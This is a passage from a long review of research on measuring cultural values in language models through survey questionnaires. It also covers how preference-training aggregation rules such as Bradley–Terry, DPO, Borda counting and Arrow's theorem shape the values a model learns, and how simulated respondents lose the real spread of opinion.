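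In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extended the method to other countries. Their test, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions from Pew's international polls and the World Values Survey. They gave it to one Anthropic model, whose answers were most like those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America. When the questions were in Russian, Chinese or Turkish, the model's answers were still not closest to those of people who speak that language.

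Asking how someone from Russia would respond moved the model's answers towards Russian ones, but partly through stereotypes. About 31% of both Russians and Americans say that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable. When the prompt mentioned Russia, the model gave this answer a probability of 73.9%.

A model can also seem to resemble a group when it has no opinions. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave 43 models 25 questions from a US census survey, on topics such as the respondent's sex and health insurance. All the models tended to pick whichever answer was labeled "A". When the researchers averaged the answers over every order of the options, those from models without fine-tuning were close to random.

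Random answers are closest to those of whichever group is most evenly divided. Suppose one country splits 30–30–20–20 over four options and another splits 70–20–5–5. A model that picks at random is 0.07 away from the first and 0.35 away from the second, so a researcher might conclude that it shares the first country's values. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also found this pattern in the opinion polls that earlier researchers had used.

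This objection is strong against results from small or untuned models, but it doesn't explain the GlobalOpinionQA results. The Anthropic model gave a 1.35% probability to choosing a strong economy over a good democracy, while 41.2% of Americans and 83.1% of Russians chose the economy. The model's answer is far from random and far from American opinion, even though the United States was among the countries whose opinions the model matched best.

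### The cultural map

The best-known evidence of a Western lean comes from *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023), which placed five OpenAI models on Inglehart and Welzel's map of the world's cultures. The final version, published in 2024, covers models from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. The map's horizontal axis runs from survival to self-expression values and its vertical axis from traditional to secular-rational values. These are the same two dimensions used in the comparison of 21 models with people in five countries.

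The map uses ten items from the Integrated Values Survey. They cover happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, homosexuality, abortion, national pride, political priorities, and whether children should learn independence or obedience. Principal components analysis, which Polis also uses to map opinions, finds a weight w for each item, and a respondent's horizontal position is

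x = 1.81 × (w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₀z₁₀) + 0.38

Here z is the respondent's answer minus the survey average, divided by the standard deviation, so it measures how unusual the answer is. The vertical position has its own weights and constants. A country's position is the average of its respondents' positions.

*Measuring the Machine* (2026) quotes Inglehart's finding that the two dimensions explain 71% of the variation among societies. Tao and colleagues, using data from individual respondents, found that the same dimensions explain only 39%. The map therefore describes differences between countries better than differences between individuals.

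Tao and colleagues placed each model on the map by telling it that it was "an average human being", asking it the ten questions, and putting its answers through the same formula. They repeated this with ten wordings, such as "a typical person" and "a world citizen", and averaged the results. All five models leaned towards self-expression. GPT-4o was closest to Finland (0.20 map units away) and farthest from Jordan (4.10).

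Some of these questions make little sense for a model. *Cultural Divergence Preservation* (2026) reprints the one about signing petitions, which people answer with "have done", "might do" or "would never do". A model has never signed a petition in its own name, so Tao and colleagues asked it to answer as an average human being. The models' answers put them next to Finland on the map, but an average person would be near the middle. Either the models leaned Western themselves or they were wrong about what the average person thinks, and the test can't distinguish between the two.

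Tao and colleagues also told each model that it was an average person born and living in a particular country. This prompt reduced GPT-4o's average distance from the named country from 2.42 to 1.57, and its distance from Jordan from 4.10 to 0.36. With the three newest models, the prompt reduced the distance for 71% to 81% of countries but increased it for others. GPT-4o's distance from Finland, for example, rose from 0.20 to 2.43.

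### Four ways to mention a country

Those models are now old. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) put 101 World Values Survey questions to four newer models: GPT-5.4, Qwen3-235B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It used 13 combinations of language and country, such as Arabic in Egypt and Spanish in Mexico. Each question came in four forms: in the local language with no mention of a country, with the user saying "I am from Egypt", with an instruction to answer as if from Egypt, and with a request to predict how someone from Egypt would answer.

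The score is the distance between the model's ordinary English answer and the local population's answers, minus the same distance after the prompt is changed. A positive score means the new prompt brought the model's answer closer to the population's.

| Model | Local language only | User from the country | Model answers as if from the country | Model predicts someone's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
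| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Changing only the language helped little, as in 2023. Asking for a prediction worked best for every model except Claude, for which all three ways of naming the country worked about equally well. The gains were largest on religion, and in countries such as Jordan, Egypt, India and China. They were small or negative in Britain, Canada and the United States, where the models' ordinary answers apparently needed less adjustment. The models did badly on trust in institutions, and GPT-5.4 missed the unusually high trust that Chinese respondents report. The Arabic model Jais gave answers slightly further from Arab opinion when asked to predict it.

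With the best prompt, GPT-5.4 was still 0.27 away from the populations on average. Some of this distance comes from the study's design. Its 21,008 answers work out to one per model, question, setting and prompt, and one answer cannot match a divided population. In the national pride example, the best possible single answer would be 0.25 away from the country.

The prediction prompt also tests knowledge about a country rather than values. A model can correctly predict how Egyptians answer a question about God without any change in its own default answer. The gains were much smaller for the prompt closest to ordinary use, in which the user mentions where she is from.

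### Changing the form of the question

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Randomness, Not Representation* that survey tests of this kind are unreliable. They tested five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. To measure stability, they asked 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, varying whether the options ran from "very important" to "not at all important" or the reverse, and whether the model had to answer with a number or in words. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

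They also tested the models on a more realistic task, judging job applications. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters in contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist, and the models rated them. Asking for reasons before the rating significantly changed the models' preferences on three of six cultural dimensions. So did changing the model's role from hiring manager to job applicant or career coach. Unlike reversing a list of options, asking for reasons is arguably not a trivial change, since people also judge differently when they have to justify themselves.

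Khan and colleagues next tested whether resemblance on a few issues predicts resemblance on others. They grouped 65 countries by six cultural dimensions, then grouped them again using fewer. With very few dimensions, the new groups matched the original ones little better than chance. This was as true of the countries' real scores as of the models' imitations, which is a reason for caution about short questionnaires in general, and about the cultural map, which has only two dimensions.

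In their last test, of steerability, they told the models to answer like people from a given country. The models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from the countries' answers as the countries' answers were from one another. Automatically optimised prompts reduced this ratio to 1.94. The comparison may be unfair to the models. GlobalOpinionQA records only the share of each country's respondents who chose each option, so each country's figure is probably an average, and averages tend to be close together. A real Japanese respondent, who has to pick one option each time, could easily be farther from Japan's average than Brazil's average is.

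Khan and colleagues also re-examined a claim by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values lives differently by nationality. When they made GPT-4o choose between saving people from two countries, it ranked some nationalities above others. But it chose "no preference" every time they added that option. A model that always takes the neutral option when it can is poor evidence for what Mazeika and colleagues called "deeply ingrained biases", though the forced choice could still bring out a bias that the neutral answer hides.

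In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) found models much more consistent. They generated 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics and checked whether a model's position changed when they paraphrased a question, translated it, asked a related one, or asked for an open-ended answer instead of a choice. Large models, such as GPT-4o and the bigger versions of Llama, were about as consistent as human participants or more so. Like people, fine-tuned models changed their answers more on euthanasia than on women's rights.

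The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Moore and colleagues mostly recorded whether a model supported or opposed something, while Khan and colleagues used questions with four ordered options. A model that moves from "very important" to "rather important" when the order of the options is reversed is still answering that the issue is important. So large models probably support or oppose many things fairly consistently, while the strength of their answers depends on the format. But comparisons between countries often depend on that strength, because national averages can differ by less than one step on the scale.

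### Repetition and the choice of measure

In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) asked six models from Google and OpenAI to imagine surveying several people about a topic and write down the replies, rather than give their own opinions. The replies were in English, Danish, Dutch or Portuguese. GPT-3.5 marked each one as for or against, and the researchers compared the share in favour with the share in real surveys.

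They then repeated the exercise in different words to check whether each model's answers were consistent. Results from two random samples of real respondents in the same country correlated at 0.66 to 0.84, and the correlations between a model's own sets of answers were lower. More consistent models also matched real opinion better, and consistency predicted the match better than skill in the language did. Some of what looks like cultural bias is therefore noise in the models' answers.

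In English, all six models matched American opinion better than local opinion, meaning opinion in the countries that speak the language. Five models did so in Dutch, three in Danish and none in Portuguese.

*On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) shows how much a researcher's technical choices can change the conclusion. Libovický compared four small models with survey data from six countries. The choices included whether the model gave only a number or reasoned step by step first, and whether the program always took the model's most probable next word or chose randomly among the likely ones. For each question, he squared the difference between the model's answer and the national average on a scale from 0 to 1. By this measure, the United States and Britain are 0.009 apart, and Germany and Iran are 0.069 apart.

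When the model Mistral reasoned before answering and randomly sampled its words, it was 0.022 from the United States, about as close as some Western countries are to each other. When it reasoned before answering the same questions but chose the most probable words, it was 0.188 away, much farther than Germany is from Iran. Libovický found that this measure needed about 100 repetitions to give a stable result, and that most earlier studies had used between one and ten.

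Libovický also found that the version of Mistral with the best score differed from people in how its answers correlated. People's opinions are only loosely correlated. Religious people, for instance, are more likely to say that mothers of young children should stay at home, but many of them disagree. He calculated how strongly each pair of answers correlated, among people and across repeated runs of a model, and measured the distance between the resulting patterns. Human populations were 0.64 to 0.95 apart, while Mistral was 1.62 from the Americans. Mistral's average answers were similar to those of Americans, but the answers of each American it simulated were much easier to predict from one another than a real person's.

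### How much is noise?

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the mapping study with twelve models and tried to separate signal from noise. They asked each of the ten map questions ten times in the same words and called the standard deviation of the answers σ_seed. They also asked it with 30 different introductions, ten wordings in each of a neutral, a friendly and a combative tone, which gave σ_prompt. The signal, σ_culture, is the standard deviation of the models' average answers to that question. They then calculated

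noise-to-signal ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

A ratio above 1 means that the noise is larger than the differences between models. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of the 117 scorable combinations of model and question (42%). The median was 0.87, and the highest was 5.56, for a question about abortion. GPT-4o had a ratio above 1 on six of the ten questions.

These figures seriously undermine rankings of models by culture based on asking each question once. They do less to undermine the claim that models lean Western, because the signal is how much models differ from each other, not from countries. If all twelve models gave nearly the same Finnish-sounding answer, the signal would be close to zero and the ratio very high, even though every model's answer would clearly differ from Jordan's.

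Adding the two kinds of noise also makes the ratio larger than the usual method would. Suppose σ_seed is 0.5, σ_prompt is 1.0 and σ_culture is 1.2. The formula gives (0.5 + 1.0) / 1.2 = 1.25, which fails the test. If the two sources of noise are independent, the usual method combines them as √(0.5² + 1.0²) = 1.12, giving a ratio of 0.93, which passes. Nguyen and Ahmad acknowledge that their formula gives an upper bound. Their threshold also applies to a single use of the questionnaire, and averaging many answers would make the random part of the noise much smaller.

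Averaging doesn't solve the problem of tone, because nobody knows which tone is right. Changing the tone moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.41 map units, but Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.11. In Tao and colleagues' results, 2.41 units is more than half the distance from GPT-4o to Jordan.

Refusals are even harder to handle. Llama-3.1-8B declined the questions about homosexuality and abortion under all 30 introductions, and AceGPT, an Arabic model, declined the one about national pride, so neither could be placed on the map. Cultures differ most on these questions, so leaving them out would bias the result, and counting a refusal as a perfectly stable answer would be worse. Nguyen and Ahmad had earlier tried to avoid one refusal by asking about "the role of God" instead of how important God is. The median ratio for that question was 1.45 with their wording and 0.95 with the survey's.

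### What remains of the Western lean

The evidence still supports the claim that language models, by default and in English, give answers typical of cultures that value self-expression. All ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place were in that half of the map, including four from China, and so were the five in the original study. Nguyen and Ahmad suspect that the questionnaire is partly responsible, since models from China and the United States lean the same way on it. But the comparison of 21 models with people in five countries found the same lean using ordinary requests for advice instead of survey questions, and two such different methods are unlikely to share the same error.

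The evidence that models are also secular is weaker. Tao and colleagues found GPT-3 and GPT-4 close to the world average on the secular axis, and Nguyen and Ahmad's models were spread widely along it. Czolgowski and Iyasele misreport Tao and colleagues as putting every model squarely in the self-expressive, secular quadrant. The 21 models did give secular advice in English, so any secular lean may depend on what people ask.

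Survey tests mostly cannot support claims that a model is closer to one country than to another. For example, a finding that GPT-4o is closer to Finland than to the Netherlands is not meaningful, because a change of tone can move a model much farther than the gap between the two countries. Small differences between two models are equally doubtful. If fine-tuning moves a model slightly closer to Chinese opinion, the researchers also have to show that rewording the questions would not have moved it as far.

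Naming a country in the prompt often brings a model's answers closer to that country's, especially where opinion is far from the Western default. This is useful for roughly predicting national opinion, but it is an unreliable way to correct bias because it makes some countries' results worse, can produce stereotypes, and works best when the user asks for a prediction instead of advice.

### What a valid test would need

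Researchers already know how to fix the simpler problems. The study in *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) put European survey questions to each model 20 times and reported how often it refused, which ranged from 0.8% to 20.8%. Libovický's results suggest asking about 100 times. Researchers should also vary the introduction and the order of the options, and fix the variants in advance so that nobody can choose the one that gives the most striking result. Khan and colleagues recommend registering the whole design beforehand, as many psychologists now do. Researchers should then publish a range for each model's position instead of a single point.

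The scores also need baselines, such as a model that answers at random and one that always gives the best single answer. Asking people the reworded questions would help too, because human answers also depend on the form of a question, and a model should not have to be more consistent than a person.

Open-ended scenarios avoid survey questions that don't suit a chatbot, such as whether it has signed a petition. A test could present a user who is deciding whether to report her brother for tax fraud, and record what the model advises. The evaluation of PLURAL took a similar approach, using dilemmas scored against the GLOBE study of managers. The drawback is that the replies are long and have to be judged, usually by another model with its own biases.

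Even a perfectly repeatable test might not measure values. Tao and colleagues point out that people's answers to the World Values Survey are related to their behavior, but that nobody can assume the same of a model. Researchers could check by giving models that are far apart on the map the same requests for advice from users in Jordan and Finland. Local judges would then rate the values in each reply without knowing which model wrote it. If a model's position on the map predicted the ratings, developers would have good reason to trust the map as a measure of models' values.

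## What aggregation does to disagreement

A trainer who had measured everyone's values perfectly would still have to combine them into one training target, and the rule for combining them can change the result completely. Suppose a user learns that a friend's wife is having an affair and asks a chatbot what to do. Reply A advises telling the friend, reply B advises urging the wife to confess, and reply C advises staying out of it. Of 100 people who rank the replies from best to worst, 51 choose the order A, B, C and the other 49 choose B, C, A.

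| Reply | First places | Head-to-head contests won | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 51 | 2 | 102 |
| B | 49 | 1 | 149 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 49 |

A wins by majority vote, because 51 people prefer it to each of the other replies. A Borda count gives a reply two points for each first place, one for each second place and none for last place. B then wins easily, since nobody ranks it last. Both results are defensible, but one would produce a chatbot that sends users to the friend and the other a chatbot that sends them to the wife.

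### How preference training picks a winner

Developers who train on preference pairs rarely choose between these rules on purpose. Most use the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, published in 1952. It gives each reply a reward r, and the chance that a person prefers reply a to reply b depends only on the gap between their rewards:

P(a preferred to b) = σ( r(a) − r(b) )

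When two answers have equal rewards, the predicted chance that a person prefers either one is 50%. If one answer's reward r is higher by 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers it is 73%, and if it is higher by 2, the chance is 88%. Training finds the rewards that make people's recorded choices most probable. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does the same, but replaces r with the scaled log-ratio of the answer's probability under the model being trained to its probability under a reference model.

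The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each reply has one true reward and that people who disagree about it are making random errors. Often they disagree because they have different values, but the training data usually don't record who made which choice. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such missing information "hidden context" and proves that Bradley–Terry training on such data ranks replies by their Borda count.

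The affair example shows why. Fitting the model to the 100 people's choices gives B a reward of 0.71, A a reward of 0 and C a reward of −0.80. These rewards imply that 67% of people prefer B to A, although only 49% do. They also imply that 82% prefer B to C, although everyone does. The two errors cancel, because the loss is lowest when each reply's predicted win rates add up to its real ones. For every reply y, summing over the other replies z,

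Σ σ( r(y) − r(z) ) = Σ P(y preferred to z)

For B, the left side is 0.67 + 0.82 and the right side is 0.49 + 1.00, so both equal 1.49. The right side is also B's Borda score divided by 100. A higher total requires a higher reward, so the rewards must rank the replies in the same order as their Borda scores.

The proof assumes unlimited data, with every pair of replies equally likely to come up, and a reward model that can give any reply any score. It also assumes that each label is one person's choice. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that many prominent systems instead reduce several labels for each pair to a majority verdict before training. The rewards then rank replies by how many head-to-head contests they win, which is known as Copeland's rule. Under that rule A wins, so a step that looks like data cleaning reverses the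 advice.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that preference training respects majorities when a single evaluator labels each pair. This is compatible with the Borda theorem, though the two seem to conflict. With one label per pair, every comparison ends 1–0, so a reply's Borda score equals the number of comparisons it won. But the "majority" on each pair is then only the one person who judged it.

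Real reward models also violate the flexibility assumption, because they use the same parameters to score every reply. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple linear reward model can rank one reply above another even though every annotator preferred the other one. The parameters that best fit all the comparisons together may get the unanimous one wrong. Later work extended the proof to more complex models. These results don't establish how often this happens.

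### From a small majority to near certainty

Training affects how often the model gives the more popular reply, as well as which reply it ranks higher. Suppose 60 of 100 people prefer one reply to another and, before training, the model gives the two equally often. The reward gap that fits a 60–40 split is 0.41, the natural logarithm of 1.5. In DPO the reward is β times the change in log-probability, so after training the popular reply is e^(0.41/β) times as likely as the other.

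With β at 0.1, a common setting, the model gives the popular reply about 58 times as often as the other, or 98% of the time. It would keep the 60–40 split only if β were 1. Developers usually stop training before the model reaches this optimum, so the real effect is smaller but in the same direction. Halpern and colleagues call the narrowing "preference collapse". A modest majority among annotators can therefore look to users like a settled question.

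### Strength of feeling

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of the customers who rate its replies come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal grant for students from low-income families. Suppose a paragraph about the grant lowers satisfaction by 1 unit for each of 80 students and raises it by 20 units for each of 20 others, who need the grant to afford college. The paragraph raises average satisfaction by 3.2 units, but 80 of the 100 students prefer the reply without it, so training on their comparisons teaches the chatbot to leave it out.

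Each comparison records which reply a person preferred, but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method using only such comparisons can always rank replies correctly by average satisfaction, no matter how many comparisons it has. Bradley–Terry training gets the order right in one special case, when hidden differences between people affect every reply in the same random way. Income doesn't fit this case, because it affects how people judge a paragraph about grants far more than one about essay deadlines.

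Giving more weight to strong feelings isn't always an improvement. People can feel strongly about excluding a minority as well as about paying for college, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Asking for ratings instead of choices also gives people a reason to exaggerate. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which three people's honest ratings of a reply are 6, 6 and 3. If the third person says 0 instead, the average falls from 5 to 4, closer to her honest rating. The median stays at 6 whatever rating she gives, but it also ignores how strongly she feels.

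Voters can also manipulate a Borda count by misreporting their rankings. If the 51 supporters of A in the affair example falsely ranked B last, A would win with 102 points to C's 100 and B's 98. Paid annotators have little reason to do this, but a campaign group in a public consultation might.

A cheaper improvement is to collect more than one choice from each person and record which choices came from the same person. If everyone makes a single comparison, a 50–50 result could mean that nobody cares or that half the population strongly prefers each option. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can distinguish these cases, given some assumptions about how people's preferences vary. PRISM and Community Alignment already include many choices from each participant.

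### What Arrow's theorem rules out

B's victory in the Borda count depends on C. Without C, A beats B by 51 to 49. If C is a real alternative, as in the example, it is useful to learn that nearly half the people consider A worse than staying out of it. But the rankings could be the same if C were just a clumsier version of B's advice, and then adding a worse copy of B would have changed the winner from A to B. People who preferred A would still rank it above both versions, and everyone would rank the clumsier version below B.

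Near-copies are a practical problem because language models produce many of them by default. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to replies with many close neighbours. It requires a numerical measure of how similar two replies are, and someone has to decide whether "talk to her first" and "give her a week to confess" are the same advice.

Changing the rule cannot remove every such problem. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow considered rules that turn people's rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking. He proved that no rule can meet all of these conditions:

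- It works whatever rankings people submit, and always gives a complete ranking without cycles.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- The collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's ranking always prevails.

Arrow's theorem leaves open the possibility of fair aggregation. Most voting rules, including the Borda count, give up independence of irrelevant alternatives, so their results depend partly on which other options were available. When annotators' preferences are aggregated to train a model, the values it learns therefore depend partly on which replies the annotators were shown.

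Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters in which three respectable rules choose three different winners:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

C wins the Borda count by 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Under instant run-off, C drops out first because it has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. The third rule, ranked pairs, uses head-to-head contests. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so the majority preferences form a cycle. Ranked pairs discards the narrowest victory, A's over B, so B wins.

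*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* cites a proof that such cycles become almost certain as the number of annotators grows. That result must depend on assumptions about the options and people's preferences, because with three options and completely random rankings, the chance of a cycle never rises above about 9%, however many people vote. But a chatbot has far more than three possible replies, which makes cycles more likely.

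One response to a cycle is to let the model choose at random. In Nash learning from human feedback, a model trains against versions of itself until no alternative would win more than half of the comparisons. For the 23 voters, the resulting model would give B 64% of the time, A 27% and C 9%. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) compares methods by how much average satisfaction they can lose in the worst case, and proves that Nash learning has the best possible guarantee. Training on Bradley–Terry rewards can lose at least twice as much. But with Nash learning, two users with the same problem could receive opposite advice, and large minorities are not protected. The affair example has no cycle, so Nash learning would always recommend A, which 49 people ranked last.

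Developers can choose among these rules. In experiments reported in *Differential Voting* (2026), changing only the training loss made a model reproduce different classical voting rules from the same preferences.

### Four remedies and their costs

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) was the earliest large attempt to make the voting explicit. It used 18.3 million choices about self-driving cars, made by 1.3 million Moral Machine players, to estimate a set of weights for each player. The weights show how much a player's choices depended on each of 23 features, such as the number of children or whether pedestrians were crossing legally. The system averages everyone's weights, adds up the weighted features of each possible outcome, and picks the outcome with the highest total. This takes a fraction of a second, whereas polling 1.3 million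 simulated voters would take far too long during a brake failure.

On 3,000 test dilemmas, the shortcut agreed with a Borda count over the individual players' models 98.2% of the time when there were two options and 95.1% when there were ten. This comparison tests the averaging and doesn't measure whether players would endorse the decisions. The average player had made only about 14 choices, which is few for estimating 23 weights.

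Noothigattu and colleagues also proved that, with a single average model, nearly all common voting rules would accept the same winner. But the averaging settles the disagreement before any voting rule is applied. If half the players give a weight of +2 to saving passengers and half give −2, the average is 0, as if nobody cared. The system also inherits the players' preferences about sex and social status. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of features is open to dispute. Some of the same researchers later used the approach with a Pittsburgh charity that distributes donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff, many of whom made up to 100 choices each. The models predicted about 90% of their choices.

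Another remedy is to protect the worst-off group. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) learns a separate reward for each group and trains one model to maximise the reward of whichever group has the lowest, with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. In the affair example, if the Borda points stand for satisfaction, B wins because it gives every group at least 1 point, while A and C each give one group 0.

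Whether the rule keeps the paragraph about the Pell Grant depends on where each group's scale starts. If rewards are measured as gains and losses, the paragraph leaves well-off students at −1, so the rule would drop it. If poorer students start far below the others, the rule would keep it. Comparisons can't show where each group starts, because Bradley–Terry choices depend only on the gap between two rewards. Adding 10 to all of one group's rewards would leave the predicted choices unchanged. The developer has to set the starting points and decide which groups count, and a small group with cruel preferences could qualify as the worst off.

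Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a distribution of rewards for each reply instead of a single number. In the simplest version, the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each reply, and the chance that people prefer a to b is

Φ( (μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide distribution indicates a reply that people judge very differently. The researchers tried this on a dataset in which some annotators had picked the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one, without telling the model which instruction applied. The replies themselves explained 53% of the variation in rewards, compared with 89% for the helpfulness data alone and 77% for the harmlessness data alone. So the method detected that the data mixed two standards.

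They then tested the reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful reply in 25.1% of cases. Another version learned a distribution of scores for each reply and judged the reply by a very pessimistic estimate, the bottom 1% of that distribution. It preferred the harmful reply in 13.4% of cases. The improvement came from the pessimistic estimate, because the same version without it preferred the harmful reply in 32.1% of cases. The pessimistic version's accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66.2%, against 68.2% for the ordinary model.

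Judging a reply by its least favorable reaction suits requests for dangerous help. On a question such as euthanasia, though, it would let the people who most dislike an answer veto it, and a vague reply would probably fare best. The experiment also used two sets of instructions, not two populations with different values. The method may be most useful for finding questions that divide people, so that a developer can decide openly how to handle them.

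Conitzer and colleagues want developers to make aggregation a separate, visible step. In their simplest proposal, a jury ranks the replies to each prompt, a published voting rule combines the rankings, and the model trains on the result. This multiplies the amount of labelling by the size of the jury. A proposal that needs less labelling is to train a model to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate a reply, then hold votes among a simulated population. The vote could also take place each time a user asks a question, and the chatbot could present the three replies with the most votes together.

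Groups that disagree could each have their own AI system, just as friends who can't agree on a restaurant might split up. But a national government may need one system for everybody, and separate AIs with different goals could conflict.

### Simulated people agree too much

Simulated voters can stand in for real ones only if they disagree about as much as real people do. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, tested this on 10,000 respondent-question pairs from the World Values Survey, spanning twelve countries. Each model received a description of about 60 words giving the respondent's age, sex, country, religion, trust in others and position on the two dimensions of the cultural map, and had to give that person's answer as a single number. The six questions covered the importance of family, whether men make better political leaders, confidence in religious institutions, confidence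 in the government, homosexuality, and wife-beating.

Accuracy is the share of the model's answers that match the respondent's own. For each question in each country, Ziaei also measured dispersion retention, which is the standard deviation of the model's answers divided by that of the real answers. A value of 1 means the simulated people are as varied as the real ones. The Western countries in the table are Australia, Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States.

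| Model | Accuracy | Dispersion retention | Five Western countries | Seven other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, pretrained only | 50.3% | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After instruction tuning | 51.2% | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After preference training | 49.7% | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Preference-trained model, fine-tuned on the survey | 57.9% | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.33 |

Instruction tuning, in which a model learns from examples of good replies, removed half of the spread and added less than one point of accuracy. Ziaei then fine-tuned the model with DPO on 100,000 answers to 15 other survey questions, using each person's own answer as the preferred one and a different answer from another respondent as the rejected one. The resulting model was the most accurate in the study and one of the least varied. Its retention was 0.16 for Ethiopia and 0.11 for Nigeria, so it gave nearly the same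 answers for all 660 Nigerians.

Ziaei calls this "consensus collapse", and it is hard to see in the accuracy scores. Always giving the most common overall answer to each question would be right 52.6% of the time, more often than the first three models in the table. Giving the most common answer in each respondent's country would raise this to 63.2%, even though the answers would not vary at all within a country. A researcher who looks only at accuracy would therefore choose the models that ignore individual differences.

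The survey-trained model answered "never" for all 1,544 respondents on whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife. In Kenya the real average was 3.44 on a scale from 1 to 10. Most developers would want a chatbot to say "never" when a user asks for its own view. But a simulated Kenyan electorate in which everyone condemns wife-beating would badly mislead anyone planning a campaign against it.

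Raising the temperature, which controls how randomly a program samples from a model's probabilities, did little to fix the problem. Ziaei's main results use a temperature of 0, at which the model always gives its most probable answer. At a temperature of 1, 3.7% of the survey-trained model's answers changed, and retention rose from 0.50 to 0.51.

Mixing models helped more. When Qwen 3.5 9B, a smaller model without survey training, supplied about 5% of the answers, retention on a held-out part of the data rose from 0.51 to 0.62, while accuracy fell from 58.3% to 57.0%. Nigeria's retention rose from 0.13 to 0.36. In another experiment, rewarding a model for giving answers that were popular in the respondent's country lowered retention to 0.21, because the surest way to earn that reward is to give the most popular answer every time.

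### How much of the collapse is real

A low retention figure partly results from asking the model for one best guess. Two Ethiopians with the same 60-word description can give different answers, but the best single guess is the same for both. Ziaei calculated that a perfect guesser who knew only the descriptions would have a retention of about 0.31. The figures for the Western countries, 0.70 to 0.87, are well above that, so they don't show a failure to use the descriptions. The figures for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya are below it, which means the model's guesses left out differences that the descriptions contained.

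The temperature experiment is stronger evidence. If the model had learned how Nigerians divide, sampling at a temperature of 1 would produce each answer as often as Nigerians give it, and the full spread would return. The spread barely changed, so the model must have put nearly all its probability on one answer to each question.

The usual training loss for language models is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real split of answers. Ziaei suggests that it pushes a model towards the average answer, but that is true of squared error. DPO is a more likely cause of the lost spread in the last step. Ziaei set β to 0.05, and by the earlier calculation even a 60–40 preference would then make one answer thousands of times as likely as the other. DPO can't explain the larger loss of spread during instruction tuning, which came before it. Ziaei tested a higher temperature alone only on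 the models trained with DPO on the survey. In a separate test, Ziaei sampled GPT-4o, which had no survey training, at a temperature of 1 and also told it to answer as one randomly chosen person who fitted the description. Its retention rose only from 0.61 to 0.68. It is still unknown how much of the spread the instruction-tuned models would recover from sampling alone. The study also has only six test questions, all in English, and the gap between Western and other countries almost disappears in the Qwen models.

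### Links between answers

A simulated population could match the real distribution of answers on every question and still combine those answers unrealistically within individuals. Suppose half of a country approves of divorce and half approves of euthanasia. These could be the same people, or two groups with no overlap. A written principle that permits both would fully satisfy half the country in the first case and nobody in the second.

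Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, tested whether models reproduce such links, though between groups rather than within individuals. They calculated the average answers of ten groups, such as Germans, women and conservatives, to about 175 World Values Survey questions. For each pair of questions, they measured whether groups that scored high on one also scored high on the other. They then compared this pattern with the one produced by a small model, Phi-3 Mini, which they steered toward each group either by describing the group in the prompt or by using a version fine-tuned on Reddit posts by its members.

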